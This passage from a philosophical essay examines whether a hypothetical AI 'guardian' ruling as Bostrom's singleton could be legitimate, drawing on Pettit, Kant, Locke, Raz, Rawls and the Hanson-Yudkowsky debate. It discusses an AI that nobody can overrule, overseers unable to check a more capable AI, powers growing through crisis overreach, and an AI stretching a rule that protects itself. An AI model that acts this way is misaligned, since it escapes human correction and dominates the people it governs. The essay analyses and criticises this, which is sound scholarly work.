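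The post also considers having the night watchman simulate a panel and do what its members would have agreed to, or work out a fair bargain between the world's powers in proportion to their strength. These methods might produce sensible answers, but the AI would have to choose what to tell the simulated members or how to measure each country's strength, and no real person could overrule it.

### Whether rules can decide anything

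The moral code in the table has no central AI or council. It could be a singleton only if it counts as an agency, and one might doubt that rules can be an agency when nobody in particular is choosing. Bostrom partly avoids this difficulty by counting the people who share a set of values as part of the agency, so the agency includes people who can choose.

Still, the followers need some way to choose together. Suppose a thousand of them enforce a code that bans any machine able to destroy a city. Somebody builds a new kind of reactor, and six hundred followers think it could destroy a city while four hundred think it could not. They have the same values and disagree only about the reactor. If the code makes the majority's judgment binding, they can act as one, even though nobody is in charge. Without such a rule, six hundred people may try to dismantle the reactor while four hundred defend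 it, with both sides sincerely enforcing the same code.

Bostrom calls it trivial that a singleton has a decision procedure, but the requirement excludes some things that enforce rules. A minefield enforces a rule against crossing a field, but it cannot decide how to respond to somebody who flies over it. A worldwide network of automatic weapons could be impossible to defeat yet no more of an agency than the minefield. The original guardian did not choose its rules, but it is different because it interprets them, makes plans and decides which machines are too dangerous to allow.

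### A guardian that retires

A singleton need not be permanent, so a guardian could also have a fixed term of, say, fifty years, during which nobody could stop it.

Hobbes might deny that such a guardian was ever sovereign. He discusses kings elected for life and Roman dictators appointed for a limited time. If other people have the right to choose the next ruler, he argues, those people were sovereign all along, because nobody can give away what they do not have. If nobody has that right, the ruler must name a successor to keep the country from falling back into civil war, so he was an absolute sovereign from the start.

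By this argument, if a world assembly is due to take over after the guardian's fiftieth year, the assembly is already sovereign in the twentieth. That may describe the assembly's rights, but the assembly cannot make the guardian do anything in that year. Bostrom's definition concerns power, so the guardian is the highest agency until its term ends.

The answer would change if the assembly could recall the guardian early. The sixteenth-century political theorist Jean Bodin regarded Rome as a democracy even under its dictators. According to the New Rambler Review's *The People Reconsidered*, he thought the old order could reassert itself "at any time". An assembly with the same power over the guardian would be above it throughout the fifty years.

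The builders might also let the guardian postpone its retirement if it judged that the world was not yet safe. The guardian would then decide whether the date applied, which is close to Schmitt's power to decide on the exception. Hobbes remarks that assemblies have lost power to the dictators they appointed more often than infant kings have lost it to their protectors. A guardian that could not postpone its retirement would avoid this danger, but it would have to retire on schedule even if a war was about to start.

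A known retirement date would affect politics long before it arrived. One commenter on the night-watchman post notes that talks about ending the night watchman's rule would depend on what happened if they failed. With a fixed date, failure would leave the world with no night watchman, so a country that expected to win the next arms race would have a reason to stall. If retirement required a consensus, failure would leave the night watchman in place, and countries happy with its rules would stall instead.

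The post mentions that countries might form a world government once the night watchman is in place, which the night watchman would allow as long as nobody was coerced. If they did so before the night watchman shut down, one singleton would follow another. Otherwise the world would stop being a singleton when the night watchman shut down.

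## The case that singleton status counts against legitimacy

Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a singleton has a right to rule, but some political philosophers think that holding unchecked power over people wrongs them even if the holder never uses it. On that view, the guardian's supremacy counts against its legitimacy, no matter how much it lets the communities decide.

### Freedom under a kindly master

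In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) defends a conception of freedom that he traces to ancient Rome. Roman republicans held that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination. One agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that it could interfere more or less as it pleased, with little difficulty or danger, even if it never does.

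Pettit contrasts this view with two others. For Hobbes, people are unfree only if something stops them from doing what they want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors we don't want to go through. Pettit replies that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will.

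The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example closer to the guardian's world. An empire rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but it mostly leaves them alone. The colonists rebel and win, and their new self-governing state passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the colonists would now be less free, which many people find hard to believe. Joseph Priestley made a similar complaint in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, writing that the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay "the last penny they have". The guardian doesn't tax anyone, but if it is able to, it could take everything people have.

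This objection applies to the guardian because nobody controls it, but it does not apply to every singleton. The citizens of a democratic world republic would together control the agency at the top, so they might be no more dominated than the citizens of a good democracy today.

### Whether fixed goals are a check

The guardian's defenders could reply that, unlike a kindly master, who might turn cruel, the guardian cannot have the goal of taxing anyone. Its goals might therefore restrain it at least as well as a constitution restrains a government.

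Pettit gives this reply some support, since he says an agent's ability to interfere varies with how agreeable it finds interfering. But he also holds that a husband with legal powers over his wife dominates her even if he wishes he didn't have them, because she can choose freely only as long as his goodwill lasts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of when power is arbitrary, and therefore dominating. The guardian's power is arbitrary on one account but not on the other.

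On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. These controls must also survive a wide range of changes in circumstances. The guardian could pass this test if everybody knew its goals and nothing was likely to alter them.

On the democratic account, the people concerned must control the power, directly or indirectly. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob does not dominate her when he refuses to return it sooner, because he is following her instructions. The guardian would also refuse people who pleaded with it, but they may never have given it any instructions, and they could not take back its power however much notice they gave.

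The procedural account also requires people to know the guardian's goals, which is harder than observing its behaviour. The encyclopedia describes a slave who avoids trouble by learning to read his master's moods, which makes him better off but no freer. People who had watched the guardian for a century without being taxed would be in much the same position, unless they also understood what kept its goals from changing.

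Even well-understood goals are a good check on the guardian only where they leave it little to decide. A goal that rules out taxation is fairly clear, but the ban on rivals is not, because the guardian decides which inventions count as threats. The charge of domination is therefore more serious against the powers the guardian uses than against those it leaves unused.

This also helps to answer a common criticism of Pettit's idea. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* explains that the idea requires people to be safe from arbitrary power in a range of possible situations, including some that never happen. The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that constraints people barely feel would then make them unfree. Someone who never encountered the guardian might well be puzzled to hear that it had dominated her all her life. If its goals were secure, the possibility of its taxing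 her might be too remote to matter, but there would still be a real chance of its misjudging an invention.

### Kant on a world without rivals

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic. Because states refuse, he proposed a "negative surrogate", an alliance to prevent war. But he also warned that many independent states, though always liable to fight, are better than one power that outgrows the rest and becomes a universal monarchy (quoted in Fang 2024, *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*). He thought that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good before it collapses into anarchy.

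Fang cites the historian Franz Bosbach, who found that "universal monarchy" meant a supreme power in Europe that could intervene by force in the affairs of every state. Such a power did not need a monarch, and on a world scale the definition fits the guardian well.

Scholars disagree about what worried Kant. Pauline Kleingeld thinks he objected only to creating a world state by violence, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as a rejection of colonialism. If either is right, Kant's warning would not apply to a guardian that every community had freely accepted. Fang argues that Kant feared the world state itself, however it came about, and gives two reasons why it would be more likely than an ordinary state to become despotic. Its business would be so remote from people's lives that they would lose interest in the public debate that restrains rulers. And without rivals, its rulers would not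 need to allow the freedom on which industry, commerce and political enlightenment depend.

Kant's point about distance hardly applies to the guardian, whose machines can enforce its rules equally well everywhere. Its lack of rivals is more worrying. An eighteenth-century king who ruined his merchants might lose his next war. If the guardian can supply its own needs, it loses nothing when people become poor or stop discussing politics. It also frees the communities' rulers from the fear of ordinary war, so they too have less reason to let their people prosper.

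Kant's formal definition of despotism counts less against the guardian. Kant calls a state despotic if it carries out laws that it made itself, whereas the guardian carries out laws that its builders made. But separating lawmaking from enforcement does little good if the builders are dead and the guardian decides what their laws mean.

Kant also warns that having good rulers does not show that a constitution is good. Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome well, but their successors, Domitian and Commodus, governed it badly. The guardian has no heirs, but it needs repairs. Even after a long record of good conduct, a faulty repair could change its goals as thoroughly as a bad emperor changed Rome's government.

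In a supplement to the essay, Kant writes that peace should come from a balance of powers in "their most vigorous competition", not from weakening them all. The guardian lets communities compete in wealth and ideas but keeps them all too weak to challenge it.

### The protections that a bad singleton removes

Bostrom is more specific about the protections a world loses when it has no rival powers. Most of them would still protect the guardian's communities from one another, but not from the guardian.

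| Protection | Against a failing community | Against a failing guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors overtake it | Yes, in wealth and technology | No, the guardian stops them |
| Outsiders invade or intervene | Partly, since neighbours may not kill | No |
| People emigrate | Yes, if another community admits them | No, its rules apply everywhere within reach |
| Inventions arrive from elsewhere | Yes, unless the community keeps them out | Only if the guardian adopts them |
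| Better societies inspire reform | Yes | No, people have no other guardian to compare it with |

Suppose one community bans all trade. It falls behind its neighbours, some members leave, and those who stay can see how much better other people live. Neighbours can't wage an ordinary war to remove its rulers, but they can send advice and offer to buy its goods. Reform may be safer than it is today, because the rulers are not allowed to kill or torture reformers. If the rulers turn to slavery, the guardian intervenes, probably more reliably than foreign armies would.

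Now suppose the guardian errs by counting a painful initiation rite as torture, although adults undergo it willingly. If one state among many banned the rite, believers could move to another that allowed it, and the first state might eventually notice that no harm had followed. But the guardian's ban applies everywhere, and no enforcer with a better definition of torture can replace the guardian.

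Bostrom compares a singleton to putting all one's eggs in one basket. Suppose ten regional enforcers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. There is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one is faulty, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten are. A single guardian has the same 10 per cent chance of a fault, but if it is faulty, it is faulty everywhere. If the regions are equally populous, the expected share of people living under a faulty enforcer is 10 per cent in both cases. But with ten enforcers, the victims of a faulty one may have somewhere to flee and somebody to help them. However, ten enforcers might fight each other.

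The variety that Bostrom recommends within a singleton would protect people against a bad community but not against a bad guardian.

### Overseeing a machine that people cannot follow

The guardian may also be much more intelligent than the people under it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent authority with a narrow task, such as checking whether states comply with treaties. It needs regular approval from human institutions, which can also suspend or dissolve it.

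On paper, this authority is much easier to control than the guardian, yet Rost finds that it has structural failures on four of six tests. Better institutions might keep its powers from expanding and prevent everything from depending on a single system. The remaining failures concern legitimacy and domination, and Rost thinks fixing them would require new political theory.

Rost compares the authority to a central bank. Legislators can read the bank's minutes, question its governor and replace her. If they learn little from the minutes, questioning her may still work, because they and their economists can judge whether inflation is under control. When an AI's abilities greatly exceed those of its overseers, all these checks weaken together, since each depends on somebody being able to judge how well the AI is doing. If three checks each miss a serious fault 20 per cent of the time, all three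 miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time when they are independent, but 20 per cent of the time when they always fail together.

Domination is also harder to remedy. Republicans usually recommend reforming an institution that dominates people, but reform may not help if the problem is the gap in ability between the guardian and the people it governs. Rost points out that a formal right to override the authority is of little use without the practical ability to exercise it. The guardian might therefore still dominate people even if they were given the power to amend it.

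Rost also describes three ways in which such an authority's powers could grow.

- Legislatures may hand it more tasks because it performs the first ones so well.
- It may exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards.
- The boundaries of its task may be unclear.

A guardian with fixed goals would refuse new tasks and would not exceed its mandate in a crisis, but it is unclear what its ban on rivals covers.

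One objection is that Rost's conclusion was inevitable. The tests come from theories that require people to be able to understand and challenge their rulers, and Rost defines the AI as something people cannot fully understand. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that not everything fails them, but none of those institutions is far more capable than its overseers, so it doesn't show that the AI could have passed. Rost's better reply is that the AI's failure exposes an assumption the theories never had to state, and people can then ask whether to keep it.

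The guardian might do better than Rost's authority on the parts of its work that are easy to check. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results, and anyone can see whether the guardian opened a locked gate. But people can't judge the ban on rivals this way, because they won't find out whether a machine would have been dangerous if nobody is allowed to build it.

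### Perfect enforcement

Even a ruler that people understood might be dangerous if it enforced its laws too well. Police and officials today lack the time and information to catch every offender. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers what would happen if AI agents could detect and punish even the smallest offence. People might no longer be able to resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and those who preferred to challenge a law in court might face penalties before the court heard their case.

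The guardian does not enforce the communities' own laws, so people could still protest against a ban on music by playing in the town square. They would be safer than many protesters today, because their rulers could not torture them. But a community could buy its own AI police, and the guardian would not stop them from seizing all the instruments before anyone could play.

Kolt's argument applies more directly to the guardian's own rules. Few people would defend a right to torture someone in protest, but the edges of the harm floor are open to dispute. Suppose the guardian counts assisted dying in public hospitals as killing, and a thousand doctors are willing to defy it. If ordinary police caught one doctor in ten, 100 doctors could argue at trial that the rule was wrong, and people might eventually learn from the other 900 cases whether abuses had followed. The guardian would stop all thousand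 doctors beforehand. People could still write articles against the rule, but they would have no cases to learn from and could not challenge it at a trial.

Kolt also warns that an AI with influence over the laws that apply to it may bend them in its own favour. The guardian has such influence because it interprets a rule that protects it. It could interpret the rule too broadly even without being selfish. If it considered missing a real rival 1,000 times worse than banning a harmless machine, it would ban any machine with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a rival. Among machines just over that threshold, it would ban roughly 1,000 harmless ones for every real rival.

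### Existing states are hard to escape too

The guardian's defenders can point out that states already hold power nobody can escape. A Norwegian can move to Canada, but everywhere that people want to live is governed by some state. If inescapable power made rule illegitimate, no state would be legitimate.

Pettit accepts that a state strong enough to protect its citizens is probably strong enough to dominate them. But he denies that it dominates them merely by being inescapable, because no agent created or maintains the worldwide system of states, which is the unintended result of many independent actions. This defence doesn't apply to the guardian, because it deliberately keeps itself inescapable by stopping anyone from building an alternative.

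Pettit also thinks citizens can keep a state from dominating them if they share equally in controlling it, through elections, courts, a free press and public protest. Someone who dislikes a new law should be able to see it as bad luck rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to her interests. The people must be able to amend the system of control, as long as no group can use an amendment to gain power over the rest. In earlier work, he also says they should be able to overthrow the system by extra-constitutional means, ideally peaceful ones.

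The original guardian meets none of these conditions. A guardian that ten major powers could amend would meet them, at best, only for people in those countries whose governments answered to them. The comparison with states therefore helps most if ordinary people control the guardian. It still helps somewhat if they don't, because many real states fall far short of Pettit's conditions, and a dictator who jails his critics may dominate people more than the guardian would.

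### Domination by one's own community

People might also be worse off without the guardian, because it protects them from domination by the people around them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without law to govern people's relations, whoever is stronger at the time can impose their will on the others. Republicans therefore think that law can create freedom as well as restrict it. If elders can enslave a woman or lock her in, they dominate her even if they have never threatened her.

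According to the encyclopedia, limiting the master's power or making people less dependent on him can reduce domination. The harm floor limits the elders' power, and the exit right makes the woman less dependent on them, at least if another community will admit her. She has gained a distant master, but the elders can do much less to her. Since republican freedom comes in degrees, she may be freer overall.

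The example of the colony doesn't show otherwise. The colonists gained freedom because they governed themselves after the rebellion, but a community that escaped the guardian might leave its members at the mercy of elders whom nobody could stop.

This is a good reason to want a strong enforcer, but it doesn't show that the enforcer should be beyond everyone's control. If people could control the guardian together without any faction taking it over, an uncontrolled guardian would dominate them needlessly. But Kolt warns that companies or authoritarian governments could gain unprecedented power by controlling AI enforcers. If that risk were high enough under every form of control, people might be less dominated under a guardian that nobody controlled.

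## The case that the label does not settle legitimacy

The objections from domination and despotism depend on a moral premise, such as the claim that nobody should hold unchecked power over other people. Bostrom's definition contains no such premise, since it covers both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic. Most theories of legitimacy would treat those two very differently, so calling a world a singleton does not by itself show whether anyone has the right to govern it.

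Bostrom also thinks a singleton could arise in different ways. One agency might gain a decisive lead in AI and use it to keep others from catching up. Or people might come to support a singleton gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the world wars. Both routes could lead to the same distribution of power, but someone living under it might well care which route the world had taken.

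### Power, obedience and the right to rule

Most political philosophers distinguish de facto authority from legitimate authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state is a de facto authority if it maintains order and people generally obey it because many of them, or an important group such as its officials, think it has a right to rule. But they may be mistaken, and a state has legitimate authority only if it has that right.

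Bostrom's supremacy condition concerns the power to force others, which the guardian could have without either kind of authority. If everybody regarded it as a usurper and left the gates unlocked only to avoid paying for new locks, it would not be a de facto authority, but it would still be stronger than all of them together. Conversely, a village judge whom everyone respects may have plenty of authority but no means of forcing anybody to do anything.

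Legitimacy can also mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) describes authority as a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them, while some theorists associate legitimacy with the justification of coercive power. A passer-by who drags an attacker off his victim is justified in using force, but he does not acquire a right to give the attacker orders afterwards. Much of what the guardian does resembles the passer-by's action, but the ban on rivals does not, because the guardian orders people who have never hurt anyone to stop building certain machines.

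### Four theories of legitimacy

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can become subject to a government without consenting to it. He thought that people could consent tacitly, and that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads agrees to obey its laws for as long as they stay.

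A. John Simmons, a philosopher who shares Locke's starting point, denied in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that living in a country amounts to consenting to its government. In his example, a chairman announces a new time for a board meeting and asks whether anyone objects. The members' silence counts as consent because they know what he is asking, have time to reply and would lose little by objecting. Nobody asks a country's residents such a question, and those who object may have to give up their homes and jobs. Simmons concludes that few people have consented to their governments, so most have no special duty to obey them. A government may do a great deal of good without acquiring a right to obedience.

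A theory of democratic authorisation replaces each person's agreement with a collective decision. Everyone has an equal say, and the losers should accept the result because ignoring it would put their own judgment above everybody else's. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy requires democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that they also disagree about whether a fair procedure is enough or the decisions must be good as well. A majority that voted to enslave a minority might satisfy a purely procedural theory, which is a strong reason to require more than a fair procedure.

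In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority should help people do what they already have reason to do. Roughly, an authority is legitimate over a person if she would act on her own reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for herself, as a patient often does by following a doctor's orders. Neither consent nor voting is essential on this account.

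Raz adds that an authority is legitimate only where getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker who chose better spouses than people chose for themselves would still have no authority over whom they married. An authority may also have a right to direct some people and not others. Raz suggests that an expert pharmacologist may not be under the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if most people are.

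In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens use political power properly only when they act under a constitution whose essentials all of them could reasonably endorse. Because people in a free society disagree about religion and how to live, the constitution must rest on reasons they could all accept. A ban on heresy fails this test of public justification because only believers could accept the reasons for it, but a ban on slavery passes.

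Rawls's test concerns what people could accept, so a government might pass it without asking anyone. In *Legitimacy beyond Consent*, Levitov (2010) observes that supporters and critics often treat public justification as abstract philosophical reasoning, in which the beliefs and practices of the people under coercion are only secondary. He argues for a more public conception of justification.

### One guardian with four origins

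Four cases can test whether singleton status settles legitimacy. The guardian is the same in each, with three rules that nobody can amend, and only its history differs. In the first, every government in the world ratifies a treaty that creates it. In the second, a company builds it in secret and switches it on. In the third, 5 billion adults vote, and 60 per cent of them choose it. The fourth takes place generations later, when everyone who was alive at the start has died. Because the guardian has the same powers in every case, either all four worlds are singletons or none is.

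| How the guardian came to power | Locke's consent, without tacit consent | Democratic authorisation | Raz's service conception | Rawls's public justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every government ratifies it | Legitimate only over people who personally agree | Partly legitimate, since some governments do not answer to their people | Legitimate where people do better by following it | Legitimate if everyone could reasonably endorse its rules |
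| One company imposes it | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | The same | The same |
| A global vote adopts it | Legitimate over the 3 billion who voted for it, if voting counts as consent | Legitimate at first | The same | The same |
| Later generations inherit it | Legitimate only over those who agree for themselves | Doubtful, since they cannot repeal it | The same | The same |

Under the consent theory, a treaty does little to make the guardian legitimate, because governments would be agreeing on other people's behalf. Locke held that even a father cannot bind his children by a promise, so it is hard to see how a dictator could bind his subjects by signing one. The global vote has a similar weakness. Locke thought people who have joined a political society must accept its majority decisions, but there is no world society that everyone has joined. The 2 billion who voted against the guardian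 would be bound only if they had agreed beforehand to respect the result.

Under the democratic theory, the vote gives the guardian a much better claim to legitimacy, but that claim weakens with time. If the voting age was 18, the youngest surviving voter 80 years later would be 98. Thomas Jefferson calculated in 1789 that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and argued that constitutions and laws should expire by then. Democracies usually address this by letting current voters repeal earlier decisions. The original guardian does not allow that, so its democratic mandate could fade while its power stayed the same.

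On Raz's and Rawls's theories, the guardian's legitimacy depends on what it does, so the verdict is the same in every row. We can show that legitimacy is independent of singleton status on these theories by varying the guardian's conduct, but not by varying its origin. If a community's own physicists are right 80 per cent of the time about whether a machine is dangerous, a guardian that was right 95 per cent of the time might have authority over them on Raz's theory, while an equally strong guardian that was right 60 per cent of the time would not. A guardian that banned pork because a god forbade it would fail Rawls's test, even though it would be just as strong as before.

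Many people will find it hard to believe that a company could seize the world and gain legitimate authority by judging machines accurately. Raz may be able to avoid this conclusion, because he recognizes authority only where getting a matter right is more important than deciding it oneself. Perhaps humanity ought to decide for itself which machines to allow, even if it decides badly. If so, a guardian that humanity chose would have a better claim to authority under his theory than one a company imposed. But people who might die from a bad decision could reasonably think that getting it right was more important.

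The origin of power also matters more in Rawls's theory than the table suggests. He was writing about constitutional democracies, where political power belongs to the citizens as a body, and the power of a company's machine would not belong to them. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he followed Kant in rejecting a world government, which he expected to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. That is a prediction, and a guardian that left communities to govern themselves might prove it wrong.

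### One guardian or two rivals

We can also reverse the test by keeping the origin the same and changing the number of guardians. Suppose every government has agreed to sign a treaty but has yet to choose between two drafts. One draft creates a single guardian. The other creates two, built from the same plans, which enforce the same rules in different hemispheres. These two guardians are equally strong and have no procedure for settling disputes, so their world is not a singleton.

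A woman in Lima whom nobody consulted has consented to neither draft. If her government is a dictatorship, it has no democratic mandate to sign either draft for her. The rules are the same under both, and so are the reasons anyone could give her for accepting them. If the southern guardian judges inventions as accurately as a single guardian would, she does equally well by following either. Under these conditions, all four theories give the same verdict on both drafts, although only one draft creates a singleton.

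A company would have no more right to impose two rival guardians on humanity than to impose one.

In reality, the rivalry would probably change how well the guardians worked. They might fight over the equator, in which case Raz's theory would favour the single guardian. They might also compete for residents by explaining their decisions better, which would favour having two. In either case, the difference in legitimacy would come from how the guardians treated people. A single guardian that explained its decisions equally well would have the same claim to obedience in that respect.

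### "A God to rule us all"

People sometimes infer that an AI at the top of a singleton must be a tyrant. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about something close to this on their shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

Part of the dispute began when Hanson called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's values and behaviour. He argued that a mind could be more powerful than any other and still be friendly if it "doesn't run around killing people or telling them what to do". He asked whether Hanson was assuming that those in a superior position always domineer. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence.

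About three weeks later, Hanson described the future he thought Yudkowsky had in mind. A small team would build an AI that improved itself fast enough to take over the world, and if the builders were wise, it would love what they told it to love. The outcome would be "a powerful unrivaled AI singleton, i.e., a God to rule us all". By writing "i.e.", Hanson took it for granted that an unrivalled singleton would rule people as a god might.

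In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied to Hanson that a good superintelligence might instead set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when nobody needed it any more. He thought it unfair to call this "a God to rule over us all", slightly misquoting Hanson, unless we would also say that a malevolent god rules us now because we age and die. He added that this was only his guess and that he would not be entitled to program it into an AI. He thought the AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

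The comparison with ageing is not very convincing. Ageing limits everyone's life, but no agent imposes it, so we cannot question anyone's right to do so. An AI that set up better rules would be an agent with goals, even if people seldom noticed it. Yudkowsky's example does show that a singleton's highest agency need not order people about, which is enough to refute the link that Hanson's "i.e." suggested.

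Hanson was not opposed to every singleton, however. He had already agreed that people might want one if they could choose what sort it was, but he was wary of the war that creating it might require. He now argued that an AI designed to consider many people's wishes would still carry out its builders' choice about how to consider them. Other people might not be grateful, and many would see the attempt to build it as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, even if both are doing what they want. By Hanson's reasoning, he thought, George Washington was just a tyrant who wanted democracy. (One commenter retorted that Washington had also crushed a rebellion by farmers.)

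Hanson mostly worried about how the AI would come to power, as consent and democratic theorists do. Yudkowsky defended it on the basis of what it would do and whether humanity could endorse its values, which is closer to Raz and Rawls. Both assumed the AI would be a singleton, so calling it one could not settle their disagreement.

Someone who accepts Pettit's account of domination can still argue that the guardian lacks legitimacy because nobody controls it. That argument does not depend on the guardian being a singleton, since it applies equally to a village elder whom nobody in the village can restrain, and such a village is not a singleton.

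### Whether a minimal enforcer needs a mandate

The guardian may still need authorisation even if it does too little for its world to be a singleton. According to *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, legitimacy is the basic standard for judging governance in all its forms, from states and international agencies to local municipalities. A town council is not at the highest level of the world order, but residents can still ask what gives it the right to fine them.

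An enforcer's task can be much narrower than a council's and still require authority. A man who stops every car on a town's only bridge and confiscates any explosives he finds governs almost nothing and may save lives, but drivers can reasonably ask who appointed him and where they can complain. An AI shield that could only jam weapons and open gates would raise the same questions, even if it were too limited to make the world a singleton.

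How much the guardian needs a mandate depends on what it does. Locke thought that where there is no government, anyone may stop and punish people who violate the rights of others. If he was right, the guardian needs no mandate to free a slave, and neither do a world government's soldiers. The need is greatest when the guardian stops harmless people from building machines or decides whether a painful rite is torture.

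### Legitimacy as a limit on optimisation

Whether an AI's legitimacy depends on its having a narrow task also matters for a more general argument about AI. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises systems that pursue an objective as though people and other AIs would not respond. In its example, competing AI booking systems learn to make phantom restaurant reservations, and the restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. Every system does its job perfectly, yet people end up unable to dine while tables stand empty, which is bad for almost everyone.

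A more capable AI might predict these responses. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that any AI could do this fully, but they argue that legitimacy would limit what it may do even if it could. They treat these limits as constraints on which solutions are admissible, not as factors to trade off against efficiency. Even a correct decision lacks legitimacy without due process. People must be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, contribute information that only they have and demand reasons. An AI should also not settle disagreements about values that a democratic society deliberately leaves open.

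The guardian seems to escape much of this criticism, because it does not try to find the best way for everyone to live and lets a monastery and a casino follow their own values. But the argument about due process still applies. If the guardian breaks up an initiation rite that it considers torture, the participants have had no chance to explain themselves, and its three rules do not entitle them to a hearing. It also favours some people's values over others' when it decides what counts as torture.

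A prohibition can also change how people treat each other in ways that its designers did not intend. Trivedi and colleagues define a quantity called equilibrium selection risk, which compares the stable pattern of behaviour before an AI arrives with the one that society settles into afterwards. If W measures welfare,

risk = W(before) − W(after).

For example, two communities might share a valley because each fears that fighting over it would lead to war. If each gains 10 from sharing, their total welfare is 20. Once the guardian bans killing, the community with more tear gas can safely take the whole valley. If it then gains 14 and its neighbour gains 3, total welfare falls to 17, so the risk is 3, even though the guardian has only banned killing. If war had been likely, the same ban would probably have raised welfare.

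The claim that legitimacy is a bound is harder to apply to the guardian. Trivedi and colleagues support it partly on the practical ground that coordination works only while people accept it, because those who consider an arrangement illegitimate will resist, evade or abandon it. Such resistance seriously threatens a market or a court, but the guardian can keep enforcing its rules whether or not people accept them, so legitimacy limits only what it is entitled to do. Trivedi and colleagues also describe these as limits that open societies impose, and some of the communities under the guardian would not be open societies.

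Their argument does not depend on whether the world is a singleton. The "singleton framing" they criticise is the assumption that an AI acts alone on the world and can treat other agents as part of its environment. Designers could make that assumption when building a booking system that rules no one, and carefully avoid it when building an AI that heads a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

### How singleton status could still matter

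The best reply is that being a singleton can indirectly affect a ruler's legitimacy, by removing some of the grounds for it or raising the standard the ruler must meet.

Tacit consent is the clearest example of a ground for legitimacy that a singleton removes. Locke thought that people who had consented only by living in a country were free to leave and either join another or found a new one in some unclaimed part of the world. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice. Hume said we might as well claim that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the ocean.

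The guardian's subjects have even less choice than the peasant, because a singleton leaves no independent settlement they could move to. Staying therefore doesn't show that they accept the guardian's rule. Two rival guardians would leave them only slightly better off, since they could choose which guardian to live under but could not refuse both.

How much this matters depends on whether residence was ever a good sign of consent. If it was, as Locke held, ordinary states can have a claim to obedience that the guardian can't. Simmons argued that it wasn't, in which case residence gave states no such claim either. People could still expressly consent to the guardian, but it would enforce the same rules on those who refused.

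Singleton status might also raise the standard of justification, because a mistake at the highest level may affect everybody and be hard to reverse. Suppose again that ten regional enforcers and a single guardian each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault, but that rivals or neighbours usually correct a regional fault within 10 years. A person chosen at random can then expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 year under a faulty enforcer. If the guardian's fault would take 100 years to correct, that person can expect 0.1 × 100 = 10 years under a faulty guardian. The guardian would need to cut its chance of a fault to 1 per cent to match the regional enforcers.

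It seems reasonable to demand better evidence before switching on such a machine, because its faults could last a long time. But some singletons would correct their faults sooner than others. A world republic that held elections every four years might correct a mistake quickly, while a dictator with perfect surveillance might never correct one, even if he ruled only a single island.

Great power can also take away a ruler's excuses. In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky asks what someone should do with unlimited power. Such a person could not claim to need to monitor or restrain others to prevent a rebellion, and anyone who still monitored or restrained them would be "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". Hanson answered that he would take such power if somebody worse was about to, and would then think very carefully and ask for advice before acting.

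The more secure the guardian's supremacy, the harder it would be to justify banning rivals as self-defence. Its power is limited, so the ban would be easier to justify if growing communities could soon overtake it. But if ten communities with a combined strength of 10 grew by 5 per cent a year, a guardian with a strength of 1 million would stay ahead for about 236 years without growing at all, unless someone made a sudden breakthrough.

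But supremacy may sometimes strengthen the guardian's claim to obedience. Each community might be willing to give up a dangerous machine only if it could be sure the others had too. If the guardian could restrain only nine of ten communities, those nine would still have a reason to arm themselves. Restraining all ten would remove that reason, which on Raz's theory would help explain why they should obey the guardian.
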